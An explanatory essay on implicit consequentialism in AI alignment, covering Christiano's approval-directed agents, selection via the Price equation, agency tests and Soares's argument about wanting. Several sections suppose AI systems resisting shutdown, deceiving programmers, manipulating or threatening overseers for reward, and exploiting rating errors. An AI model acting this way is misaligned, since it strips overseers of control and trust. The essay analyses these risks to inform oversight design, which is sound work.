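# Implicit consequentialism in AI alignment: behaving as if for consequences without being designed to

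## What "implicit consequentialism" means

AI alignment is research on getting artificial intelligence systems to do what their builders and users intend. Much of its theory concerns what the field calls consequentialist reasoning, in which a system picks an action because it predicts that the action will lead to an outcome it ranks highly. "Implicit consequentialism" is a name for cases in which a system behaves as though it decided this way although nobody gave it goals of its own. Writers have used the phrase in two different senses. In the user sense, a machine without goals carries out the goal-directed reasoning of the person who directs it. In the selection sense, a process such as training or natural selection keeps whatever behaviour had the right effects, so the surviving behaviour looks as if someone had chosen it for those effects.

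Implicit consequentialism matters because many proposals for controlling AI restrict a system to narrow outputs, such as an answer to a question, a forecast, or one step of a longer task. This restriction is reassuring only if nothing steers those outputs toward wider effects. Designers can easily leave explicit goals out of a system, but doing so may not prevent such steering.

### Choosing actions by their predicted outcomes

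The standard exposition is Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on a wiki that holds much of the early vocabulary of alignment. Its opening illustration is a trip to the airport. The traveller has no fondness for airports; she goes because she predicts that going will put her in Oxford tomorrow. Arbital breaks this kind of reasoning into four requirements. A system must be able to

- predict, or at least guess, the outcomes of different actions,
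- rank outcomes from lowest to highest,
- search for actions that it predicts will lead to high-ranking outcomes, and
- output those actions.

A chess program that looks many moves ahead meets all four. It predicts by playing out its own moves and the opponent's replies on an internal board, ranks wins above draws and draws above losses, searches the tree of possible continuations, and outputs the move whose continuation looks best. Because predictions are usually uncertain, the program also needs a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the program can weigh outcomes by their probabilities. With only a ranking, it could not choose between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing.

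The chess program is a consequentialist over a very small domain. It predicts only board positions, so it will never try to win by distracting the other player. People, by contrast, follow chains of cause and effect across domains. In Arbital's example, a chess move wins a game and then a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rental car that someone drives to the supermarket to buy milk. Arbital describes this ability to cross domains as a critical aspect of human intelligence, and says that most of an AI's impact is likely to come, in a certain sense, from its being a good enough consequentialist.

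Some means help with almost any goal. Money and being alive, for example, both help with buying milk and with reaching Oxford. An instrumental goal is something that a system pursues because it helps with many other ends. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a formal definition of agency, gives the two usual examples, acquiring resources and preserving oneself. Arbital's more pointed examples are resisting being shut off, building subagents and deceiving the programmers. A system doesn't need a survival instinct to pursue such goals. If it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips they contain, and predicts fewer paperclips if someone switches it off, the results of its search will include staying switched on.

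In alignment, "consequentialism" refers only to how a system chooses its actions, whereas in moral philosophy it is a theory about what makes an act right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes act-consequentialism as the view that an act is right when no available alternative has an outcome that ranks higher. This theory doesn't specify how to choose acts, so a person could accept it and still decide everything by habit. *It was never contended by a sound utilitarian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the alignment usage to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of the field, and calls it "decision consequentialism" to distinguish it from the moral theory. In Yudkowsky's sense, the utility function can be anything, so a system that weighs every action by its effect on the world's stock of paperclips is a thorough consequentialist even though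 no moral theory recommends acting that way.

### Consequentialism that belongs to the user

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's short page *Implicit consequentialism* (last edited on 3 February 2016) imagines a machine that always takes the action its user would have told it to take. The machine behaves like a consequentialist when its user reasons like one. Suppose the user wants to win a contract and would, on reflection, tell the machine to write to three suppliers and then redraft the bid, so the machine does both. An observer who saw only these actions might well conclude that the machine wanted the contract, but the user did all the predicting, ranking and searching, and the machine amplified that reasoning without adding a goal of its own.

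This machine is attractive for safety because its designers don't write down a goal, and much of the worry in alignment is that designers will get the goal slightly wrong when they do. Christiano called this the best case for act-based approaches, which are designs that aim at the user's short-term preferences about the next action.

He added two caveats. The first was that the system "may be optimizing internally, and is itself optimized". His aim was for all of this optimisation, wherever it takes place, to reflect and amplify the user's preferences, but he gave no argument on the page that training would achieve this. The second was that the user's reasoning is imperfect, so the user may want help that goes beyond what he or she could have worked out. He hoped that people working with AI systems would form teams with more foresight than the individual systems they oversee. "This project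 doesn't seem easy," he concluded, "but I feel optimistic."

The first caveat contains two separate worries. The first is that a system optimises internally, which means it has acquired its own machinery for searching over options (a learned optimiser). The second is that a system "is itself optimized", which doesn't require such machinery. An outside process has shaped the system by keeping what scored well, and that process may have favoured effects the user never had in mind. This second worry is the selection sense of implicit consequentialism, and Christiano's page already included it when a commenter claimed the phrase for it.

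### Consequentialism without a model

The comment beneath Arbital's *Implicit consequentialism* page opens with "Darn it" because the commenter had wanted to use the same words for something else. The surviving text is unsigned. Its usage matches Yudkowsky's, and he may well have written it, but nothing on the page confirms that.

The commenter distinguished two ways in which a process that optimises for Y can also optimise for X. An explicit optimiser has a model in which X matters to Y, so it forms goals about X and searches for strategies that affect X. An implicit optimiser has no such model. It favours more Y, and ends up favouring X as well, provided that X varies and is causally relevant to Y. In the commenter's example, natural selection optimises implicitly and humans optimise explicitly. The commenter suggested calling Christiano's idea "proxy consequentialism" instead, which is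 apt enough, since Christiano's machine acts as the user's proxy.

Arbital's article on consequentialist cognition uses the term "pseudoconsequentialism" for much the same thing as the selection sense. It is a fair approximation to say that spiders weave webs because the webs will catch prey for them to eat. This "because" points from a future meal to a present action, just as the traveller's "because" points from Oxford to the airport, but the spider doesn't need to foresee the meal. Ancestral spiders differed in what they spun, those whose webs caught more prey left more offspring, and the offspring inherited the spinning. Here Y is reproduction and X is the web's ability to catch prey. Over millions of years, selection on Y produced a highly effective device for X, although neither the spider nor natural selection represented X as a means to Y.

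Learning within a single lifetime can have the same form. A rat that has learned a maze takes a series of turns because that series previously ended at the food. Arbital's machine example is a system trained to play Pong, a simple video game version of table tennis, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and the training process strengthens whatever earned reward. The trained system may be repeating patterns of movement that won points before, without predicting what each movement will lead to. As long as the game stays the same, those movements keep winning, and it remains useful to say that the paddle moves as it does because the move will win the point.

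Arbital makes a related observation about chess programs. A weak program can be described by its habits, such as pushing pawns or grabbing the centre. As play improves past the human level, such descriptions stop working, and the best anyone can say about the next move is that it will help to win. A commenter named Eric Rogstad pointed out that this claim is a little too strong. An expert could conceivably tell a daring superhuman program from a defensive one without being able to beat either, and style could presumably survive wherever several moves win equally well. But the observation helps show why implicit consequentialism is hard to recognise from outside, since "it does whatever will win" describes a sufficiently good player whether it looks ahead or repeats what worked.

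Instrumental goals can also arise this way, since the argument for them requires only pseudoconsequentialism, according to Arbital. If variants of a system differ in how much computing power they take up, and those that take up more score better, then training favours taking up computing power. But selection can act only on differences that affected the score, so a system that never had an opportunity to resist shutdown during training has not been directly selected to resist it.

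### The Price equation

In biology, the Price equation describes exactly how selection on one quantity changes another quantity correlated with it. George Price derived it around 1970, and *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) gives the modern form. For any numerical trait, the change in the average value from parents to offspring is the sum of two terms. The selection term is the covariance, across parents, between the trait and fitness, where fitness means a parent's relative contribution to the next generation. The transmission term is the fitness-weighted average difference in the trait between each parent and its offspring.

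If offspring are exact copies, the transmission term is zero. Write X for the trait and Y for the raw quantity in proportion to which copying takes place. Dividing Y by its mean turns it into relative fitness, and the equation becomes

change in mean X = Cov(Y, X) / mean Y.

In a hypothetical example of implicit consequentialism, a company runs four recommender systems, programs that pick which videos a user sees next. Each system shifts its users' tastes by some amount (X) and gets some number of clicks (Y). At the end of the month, the company reallocates traffic among the systems in proportion to their clicks.

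| Recommender | Taste shift X | Clicks Y | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 25% | 21.7% |
| B | 1 | 11 | 25% | 23.9% |
| C | 2 | 12 | 25% | 26.1% |
| D | 3 | 13 | 25% | 28.3% |

The mean taste shift starts at 1.5 and the mean number of clicks at 11.5. The average of XY is (0 + 11 + 24 + 39) / 4 = 18.5. Subtracting the product of the two means, 1.5 × 11.5 = 17.25, leaves a covariance of 1.25. Dividing this by the mean number of clicks gives a change of about 0.11, so the mean shift rises to about 1.61. The last column of the table gives the same figure.

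Neither the recommenders nor the company aims to change anyone's tastes, and the company looks only at clicks. One month's effect is small, but if the company repeats the procedure and the numbers hold, the mean shift reaches about 2.39 after ten rounds and about 2.98 after fifty. It stops short of 3 because recommender D has nearly all the traffic by then, which leaves little variation for selection to act on.

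Gardner, following Price, rewrites the selection term as the slope of the best-fitting straight line of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. In the illustration, each extra unit of taste shift goes with one extra click and the variance of X is 1.25, so 1 × 1.25 / 11.5 gives the same 0.11. This form closely matches the definition in the Arbital comment, because the variance is zero unless X varies and the slope is zero unless X is correlated with Y. A developer can counteract implicit selection for X through the transmission term, provided somebody has noticed X and can measure it. For example, if the company's engineers cut each recommender's taste shift by a tenth whenever they copy it, the mean falls to about 1.45 despite the selection.

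The equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of its terms, and Gardner states that it does not predict what any particular population will do. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly this, and that the equation is useful as a general definition of selection. For alignment, this means that the equation can show how selection for clicks raises taste-shifting, given the covariance, but only observation can establish that the covariance exists.

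Another caution is that covariance measures any association, while the definition in the comment requires X to be causally relevant to Y. Suppose the four recommenders also differ in thumbnail size, with D having the largest and A the smallest, and the thumbnails bring in all the extra clicks. The table would look the same, and the mean taste shift would still rise to 1.61. But the process would be selecting for large thumbnails, and taste-shifting would increase only because it happened to accompany them. A new variant with small thumbnails and a taste shift of 4 would spread if shifting tastes causes clicks, and would gain nothing if it doesn't. Finding out which is true requires an intervention, such as changing the thumbnails and nothing else. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* credits Otsuka and Okasha with using Judea Pearl's methods for reasoning about interventions to give the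 Price equation a causal interpretation.

Of course, developers do not usually train a neural network by breeding copies of it. They keep one network, estimate on a small batch of examples how the score would change with each of its parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour), and nudge every parameter in the direction of improvement. This is stochastic gradient descent. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that the two procedures share one mathematical form. He writes the change in the parameters θ as

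Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f is typically the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The matrix M rescales the step, b includes other systematic influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. In a population, M is the covariance matrix of the traits and f contains the slopes of fitness with respect to those traits, so Mf is the selection term of the Price equation. As the population shrinks toward a single point, these slopes become the gradients used in machine learning.

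The result extends to behaviour by the chain rule. Let X be some measurable behaviour of the network and Y its score. A small plain gradient step of size η changes X by approximately η(∇X · ∇Y), where ∇X and ∇Y list how much X and Y respond to each parameter. X therefore rises if adjusting the parameters to improve the score also increases X on balance. The product has the same role here as the covariance among the recommenders, and the same weakness, because two behaviours can share parameters without either causing the other. Frank presents his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It shows that the selection sense can apply to training in principle, but it doesn't establish which behaviours training actually favours.

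### Telling the two apart by changing the environment

Since implicit and explicit consequentialism can produce identical behaviour while conditions hold steady, the natural way to separate them is to change the conditions. Arbital's example is birth control. Natural selection shaped human desires in an environment in which sex led to children. Contraception broke that link, and the desires did not change when it did. Human genes reflect the consequences that their predecessors had in the ancestral environment, whereas a planner whose one aim was reproduction would have adjusted on hearing the news. (People do plan explicitly, of course, but for ends of their own, and contraception is one of their plans.)

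Kenton and colleagues use this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies to the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these success rates swap. A mouse that chooses by predicted outcome switches to the left once it knows of the change and still finds the cheese 70% of the time, while a mouse that goes right out of habit finds it only 30% of the time.

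Whether something counts as an agent under this definition depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the attached thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most reinforcement learning. The trained policy is frozen and will not adapt, but training it again in the altered environment would produce a different one. On their account, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them, which nearly restates the selection sense.

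Researchers have since run the test on trained Pong players. The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so its position is a good clue to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) describes earlier work which found that trained players rely on this clue and perform worse when experimenters hide the opponent or alter its behaviour. Maps of what the network attends to had not revealed this reliance, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they should. One modification in the 2025 study makes the opponent stand still whenever the ball is travelling toward the trained player, which should not make the game harder.

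Blüml and colleagues extended the approach to 17 Atari games with one to four variations each, mostly simplifications, and every type of trained agent they tried lost performance overall. They also recruited 128 people to play 15 games and a variation of each, and report that the people adapted far better. The drops were uneven, and one agent, IMPALA, still averaged above the human expert level on the modified games, so a habit can remain quite effective after the conditions that produced it have changed. The agents were also networks trained on one game at a time and frozen afterwards. A system that can read a description of the change could use it to respond, which these agents had no chance to do.

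That last point limits what anyone can infer from a failure. The mouse switches sides only if it knows that the cheese has moved, so an explicit planner with an outdated model will go the wrong way, just as a creature of habit would. Success is also ambiguous, because a system that met both arrangements in training may have learned a separate habit for each and can switch between them without predicting anything. The cleanest evidence of explicit consequentialism is therefore a correct adjustment to a change that training never included, based only on information about the change, before any reward or penalty could teach it.

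Christiano's machine passes the same test. If its user learns that the contract has gone to someone else, the machine immediately stops writing to suppliers, because the user would now tell it to stop. It responds as quickly as its user does, so an experimenter who watched only the machine could not tell from this result whether the goal was the user's or the machine's own.

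## Christiano's proposal that the consequentialism should come only from the user

Christiano proposed his goalless machine as part of an answer to what he called the AI control problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. His blog essay *Scalable AI control* argues that AI should be as useful for promoting human values as for promoting anything else, with any gap kept as small as possible. By this measure, an obedient system can still fail if the same technology would be far more capable when used to pursue something simpler, such as profit. According to the slides for a talk of the same title (Christiano, 2017), if the aligned version of a system falls short of this benchmark, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI will grow in influence.

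### Why a reward button and imitation both fail

Christiano calls a control technique scalable if it keeps working as AI systems become more capable, without a steady supply of new ideas. He tolerates small disadvantages, such as making future systems 1% harder to deploy. He rules out techniques that depend on insights nobody has had yet, or on an amount of extra work that is large compared with AI research as a whole. For systems that learn from feedback, he suggests imagining one that always picks the output with the highest reward, and asking whether the technique would still work.

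Christiano offered this as a way to find research problems, not as a forecast. He guessed that doing nothing special would turn out to be enough. But he points out that an engineer designing next year's car doesn't skip the safety work because next year's car will obviously have all reasonable safety features. Taylor (2016) and her co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adopted a similar standard, citing Christiano. They consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of a particular strategy.

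A reward button fails this standard. Suppose a user presses a button to reward a reinforcement learner each time it succeeds at a task. With weak systems this would be fine. But once the learner plans parties better than the user can judge them, it will produce plans that look good to the user, which may not make for a good party. The learner also optimizes for the reward signal rather than the user's satisfaction, so a capable one may manipulate, deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed. If its own income depended on party planning, the same learner would apply all its skill to throwing profitable parties, so the gap between how well it serves its own goals and how well it serves the user widens as it improves.

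Copying people avoids the button but also copies human limitations. To teach a car to drive, engineers could record an expert's actions along with the car's sensor readings, train a model to predict those actions, and have the car do whatever the model predicts. A human driver takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, even when expecting them, so a faithful copy will respond just as slowly. Better learning makes the copy more exact, but it doesn't make the driving much better than a human's. A system that aims to arrive quickly and smoothly without crashing will eventually outperform it.

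### Three act-based designs

Christiano's alternatives are three kinds of act-based agent, a term he credits to Yudkowsky. Suppose a user wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone.

- An approval-directed agent considers the messages it could send and picks the one that the user would most approve of.
- An imitation learner sends the message that the user would tell it to send.
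- A narrow value learner works out that the user wants Tuesday and wants nobody put out, and takes the actions that the user would prefer in light of those aims.

The appointment example comes from *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, where Christiano contrasts it with a much more ambitious system, one that learns its user's long-term preferences so well that it could keep pursuing them if the user died tomorrow.

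The term "implicit consequentialism" was coined for a machine that does exactly what its user would tell it to do, which makes it an imitation learner. Taken literally, this machine has the same defect as the car that brakes late. Christiano proposes strengthening the user, who might spend several days on a decision that the AI makes in seconds, delegate it to trusted experts, or consult other act-based agents. The user then only needs to be close to the AI in ability.

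Christiano most liked these designs for their tolerance of error. Even a crude model of people is enough to predict that a user wouldn't approve of being killed, order it or prefer it. He pictured the right behaviour as lying within a wide crater of good-enough behaviour, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating the answer. A system that landed anywhere in the crater would eventually reach the right behaviour.

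### Approval direction step by step

Christiano worked out the approval-directed design in *Approval directed agents*, with an overseer named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. To choose what to do, Arthur

1. considers each available action,
2. estimates the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide, and
3. takes the action with the highest expected rating.

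If R(a) is the rating Hugh would give to action a, Arthur takes the action a that maximises E[R(a)], where the expectation is over Arthur's uncertainty about that rating.

Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would give. One person can therefore oversee many agents, and Arthur can predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had assistants, computers and far more time than any real decision would allow. Hugh can also rate smaller steps, such as Arthur's choices about which lines of play to examine in chess, and the program as a whole could then become much stronger than he is. For a single decision, though, the weaker of Arthur and Hugh sets the limit, since Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both.

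Hugh should rate an action more highly when he expects better consequences from it, but the size of the ratings matters too. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it believes has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for turning back, so it drives across.

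Christiano suggests two remedies, and thinks Hugh should probably use both. One is for Hugh to rate crossing highly only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. The other is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome would be. The lower half of this table illustrates the second remedy with invented ratings, which go outside the scale from 0 to 1.

| Rating rule | Action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
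|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action gets 1 | Turn back | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings follow outcomes (illustration) | Cross | 1 | −1000 | −9.01 |
| Ratings follow outcomes (illustration) | Turn back | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Arthur now turns back. With these numbers, it would cross only if the chance of collapse, p, were below about 1 in 10,000, where 1 − 1001p equals 0.9.

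The lower half of the table is in effect an expected-utility calculation using Hugh's utilities. Arthur is cautious about bridges only because of Hugh's −1000, which is what Christiano meant by consequentialism flowing through the user's head. The example also shows how much the overseer has to get right, because under the simpler rule even a perfect predictor of Hugh's ratings takes the risk.

### Whether new goals enter

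Arthur maximises Hugh's rating of the action itself, not the ratings it will collect later. Suppose it could flatter Hugh today so that he rates everything more generously tomorrow. A system maximising its approval over time would do this, but Arthur will do it only if Hugh, thinking it over, would rate the flattery highly.

The distinction is harder to maintain if Arthur learns what approval means from examples of Hugh's ratings. A clever enough Arthur will realise that the rating is whatever Hugh later enters, which may depend on what Arthur does now. Threatening Hugh could then have a high predicted rating, unless Arthur predicts what Hugh would say without the threat. Christiano maintained that Arthur would not try to manipulate the ratings, but he wouldn't have used this version in a high-stakes setting.

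Christiano conceded on his Arbital page that the system may be optimising internally, which makes the claim harder to defend. Predicting Hugh is difficult, so Arthur may run a calculation because it expects the result to improve its prediction, and that is already choosing an action for its outcome. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano answers that internal decisions can be approval-directed too, so that Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. He thought this might work better than maximising approval of the final action, because Hugh will sometimes overrate an action he has misunderstood. A search for the highest rating may find those mistakes, but an agent that takes only approved steps has no reason to look for them.

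A computer can't check every operation for Hugh's approval, because working out whether he would approve of moving data between memory registers itself requires moving data between registers. Christiano accepts this and replies that goal-directed programs are no different. At the lowest level, any program executes its next instruction or follows a simple heuristic. Someone may have chosen the heuristic because it tends to produce approved actions, but following it doesn't involve thinking about approval. This reply ends the regress by shifting responsibility to whoever, or whatever, chose the heuristics.

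In *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year later, Christiano compares two ways to organise such an agent's internal decisions. Each decision could have its own approval function, which ranks the options at that step. Alternatively, every decision could serve the approval of the final action, which makes the inside of the agent goal-directed much as usual. He prefers separate functions where they are feasible. He also suggests that backpropagation, which works out how each part of a neural network should change to improve the final score, can be viewed as a rough way to derive them. If it is too rough, the internal decisions may end up serving the approval of the final action by default.

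Christiano thought that even this would be tolerable, because a flaw in the internal reasoning would have to cause irreversible trouble while the system was choosing a single action. That is reassuring when the choice is brief and self-contained, but less so when the system uses tools and runs for hours before it delivers a result.

Christiano left open whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He called this "probably the most important follow-up question" and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. In an online discussion, he also laid out an argument against relying on predictors, which he called mostly right. According to the argument, a system that predicts intelligent planners well probably has something consequentialist inside it, and if the designers didn't put it there, a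 brute-force search produced it in a form they don't understand. He rejected the conclusions that others drew from this about which research to do. In reply, Jessica Taylor described one way a predictor could fail. It might become very good at planning towards objectives but only mediocre at working out which objectives people have. It would then predict human plans well during training but occasionally produce a plan for the wrong objective afterwards.

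Christiano also concedes that the system is a product of optimisation, which makes the selection sense relevant. *Approval directed agents* considers a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and keeps those that score well. The designers would have no control over the winner's internal behaviour, and should expect it to be optimised for whatever measure the search used. High approval in every test would not guarantee high approval elsewhere, just as natural selection did not make people reliably maximise reproduction. Christiano thought that, "fortunately", anyone was unlikely to produce a whole agent this way, though he expected similar searches to produce components.

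This part of the case has weakened the most over time. Developers who train a large network end to end on a final score don't choose its internal decisions, just as they wouldn't in a black-box search. Gradient descent isn't strictly a black-box search, though, because it uses the network's internal structure to compute each update. Christiano's defence was that people building goal-directed agents face the same problems. That may be a good reason to prefer approval direction, but it doesn't show that no new goals enter the system.

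### Going beyond the user's foresight

The remaining caveat is that users want help with things they couldn't have worked out themselves. In 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse and permanently give up a large space of things their AI could do. If they routinely approve such designs and reward whatever works, they are selecting for results achieved by means they don't understand. Refusing makes their system fall behind others whose owners are less careful.

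Christiano's hope rests on the difference between judging an action and judging a whole future. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to know which box is more likely to contain it given what the AI knows, not where the diamond actually is. In general, *Abstract approval-direction* argues, the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows and nothing more. This is far less than they would need to evaluate the next billion years, but it is still a lot if the AI understands some physics that the overseer doesn't. AI assistants would have to supply the missing knowledge, perhaps in sessions lasting a week, and Christiano considered it a big open question whether these would leave people well enough informed.

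### Objections from Yudkowsky and Carey

Yudkowsky doubted that act-based agents would tolerate errors as well as Christiano expected. In Christiano's account of the objection, a system that learns to predict people might settle on a generalisation such as "the human takes and approves actions that maximise expected utility", but with a notion of utility that differs from the human's. In some unfamiliar situation, the action that maximises this utility might involve killing the users, and the system would predict that they approve of it.

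Christiano replied that such a prediction would be comically bad, and that a system wouldn't need a deep theory of human values to notice. It would only have to infer that a person won't do something they say would be a catastrophic mistake. The system also wouldn't have to get a strange case right at the first attempt, as long as it recognised that its hypotheses disagreed and treated the case as uncertain. He also thought that expected utility was a poor model of people in ordinary life, so a competent predictor would have abandoned it long before any strange case arose.

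The premise about words and deeds is easier to grant now that language models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Christiano thought that which parts of human judgement would be hard to learn was an empirical question, but Yudkowsky also feared that the answer might not come before mistakes become fatal. A small model might appear to have learned a concept perfectly only because its test problems resembled its training problems.

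Ryan Carey raised a separate difficulty. He granted that actions close to what people normally do may well be safe, but an agent that optimises over all possible actions will look far outside that range. Suppose Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings accurately except for one action in a million, which Arthur rates far too highly. A person choosing among twenty ideas will almost never come across such an action. A search through ten million will find about ten, and Arthur will choose one of them because they have the highest predicted ratings. Carey contrasted this with quantilising, in which a system picks an action at random from the higher-rated part of a known distribution of human actions instead of taking the maximum. That keeps the agent near familiar behaviour but limits how far it can surpass people.

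Christiano's essays offer at most a partial answer. Internal approval would help if Hugh disapproved of searching for his mistakes. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano adds that an agent trained on human ratings has an incentive to manipulate them only through the actions it shows to a person, not through the much larger number it carries out. But he concedes that the agent would optimise those shown actions so that merely looking at them distorts the person's judgement, and that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

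### How narrow is narrow?

All of this assumes that there is a recognisable difference between narrow preferences and broad ones. Christiano doubted that anyone had yet identified it, and illustrated the problem with a machine choosing a chess move. Its user might have preferences about

- the move (castling looks best),
- its consequences (don't lose the bishop),
- the outcome of the game (win),
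- what follows from that (people respect the user's research team), and
- the distant future (a fulfilling life).

Preferences can also apply at a smaller scale, to the individual steps of thought that produce the move. Many things change between the smallest scale and the largest, and Christiano said he didn't know which of them mattered, at what scale outcomes would be robust to errors, or at what scale learning would be feasible.

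The user's aims are also connected. The user prefers castling because it helps to win, and may want to win for the sake of the team. When someone rates a move after long reflection, all of these aims can influence the rating, and through it the move the system chooses. Restricting a system to the next action therefore doesn't remove wide aims from its outputs, and at best keeps out aims that the user doesn't share.

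*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* lists several instrumental goals that a narrow value learner could learn from its user, including staying in effective control of AI systems and "acquiring resources and other influence in the world". The system could pursue these goals with all of its ingenuity. Acquiring resources is also one of the standard instrumental goals that make people worry about consequentialist AI. Christiano replies that the resources would remain under meaningful human control if users want that, which depends on the system having learned a robust concept of meaningful control. The system must also have learned that resources are a means, because a system that mistook them for an end would keep accumulating them after its user had stopped needing any.

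### Iterated amplification

Most of these difficulties become easier if the overseer can keep up with the agent, and Christiano's later work was largely about how to make that possible. His 2017 slides describe a basic loop in which an expert trains a weak agent, and the two then work together and think for longer to find better decisions. The process repeats with this more capable partnership in the expert's place. For the loop to work, the expert and the agent, given the extra time, must outperform the agent alone and remain aligned.

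Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* summarizes the scheme and compares it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero's neural network quickly suggests promising moves. A search then looks ahead from those moves to find better ones, and training teaches the network to suggest the better moves directly. In Christiano's scheme, the search is replaced by an amplification step, in which a person works with copies of the current model. The distillation step then trains a new model to reach the same judgements quickly by itself.

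Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017, and eventually ran its language model alignment team. He had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him in December 2021. While he was at OpenAI, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) published the main experimental paper, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Their method builds up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems, with no external reward function. They report that it efficiently learned complex behaviour in algorithmic environments. This result supports the claim that the loop can learn, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a person's preferences would be preserved over many rounds, because the answers to algorithmic problems don't depend on anyone's values.

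The earlier caveats also apply to distillation, because training keeps whatever reproduces the team's judgements, however it works internally. Christiano expected either amplification or distillation to contain almost all of the difficulty.

The French AI safety centre CeSIA teaches iterated amplification in its textbook, with language models as the assistants. In its medical example, one model finds relevant studies, another summarises them, and a team of experts reviews the summaries before deciding on treatments. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested the approval-directed idea more directly by studying MONA, a training method that rewards each step according to an overseer's judgement of it and ignores the step's later consequences. MONA doesn't include a loop in which the overseer grows stronger along with the agent.

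## Whether competence at hard tasks implies acting as if for goals

Christiano hoped that a machine could be very useful while all of its consequentialism came from its user. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a reason to doubt this that applies however the machine works. He argued that a system able to finish long and difficult tasks will act as though it wants something, because finishing such tasks consists largely of acting that way.

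### The argument from obstacles

Soares uses "wanting" to describe behaviour: a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever is going on inside it. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A strong chess program already meets Soares's definition within the game, since it reaches checkmate however the opponent plays.

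Suppose a company asks a system to organise a conference six months away. The venue floods, and then the main speaker cancels. To deliver the conference, the system has to notice each problem, find a way around it and return to the same target rather than take up a new aim. It can't prepare all of its responses beforehand. Soares had pointed out in an earlier discussion that a plan with a branch for every possible surprise quickly becomes too large to write down, and that even a chess program can't list its moves at the start of a game. A system that reasons as it goes is a compressed form of such an exhaustive plan.

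He also claimed, while admitting he gave even less argument for it, that the target need not be the one developers trained for. Just as natural selection produced people with aims other than reproduction, training might produce an AI that overcomes obstacles in pursuit of "a tangled web of correlates" of its training objective. Developers who tried to switch off such an AI would be another obstacle to it.

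Soares called his main point almost tautological, which limits how much can follow from it. A system that reliably makes conferences happen does steer toward that outcome. The worrying conclusion depends on two further claims. The first is that the system's target may differ from the intended one, and the second is that its skill at getting around floods and cancellations will extend to getting around developers. Human evolution supports the first claim, but only by analogy.

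### Wanting what the prompt asks for

In the comments, Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in this sense, but thought Soares had overstated the connection with long tasks. A system may be very good at working out which action would produce the most X and, if asked about Y instead, may do the same for Y. Its skill at finding means to a given end leaves open whether it has an end of its own.

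Christiano pointed out that language models already met Soares's definition. When prompted to achieve something, they propose methods and ways around obstacles, and they often succeed when given tools to carry out the steps. But the user can change what such a system "wants" by typing a different prompt. The usual arguments for AI risk are about systems whose aims people can't control or test, so persistence alone isn't enough to support them. Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it moved between these two meanings of wanting.

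He did expect some systems to acquire aims of their own in another way. He thought a system that gets high reward across many contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently accompanied reward in training. This is close to the selection sense, and it depends on which behaviour was rewarded in training rather than on how long the tasks were.

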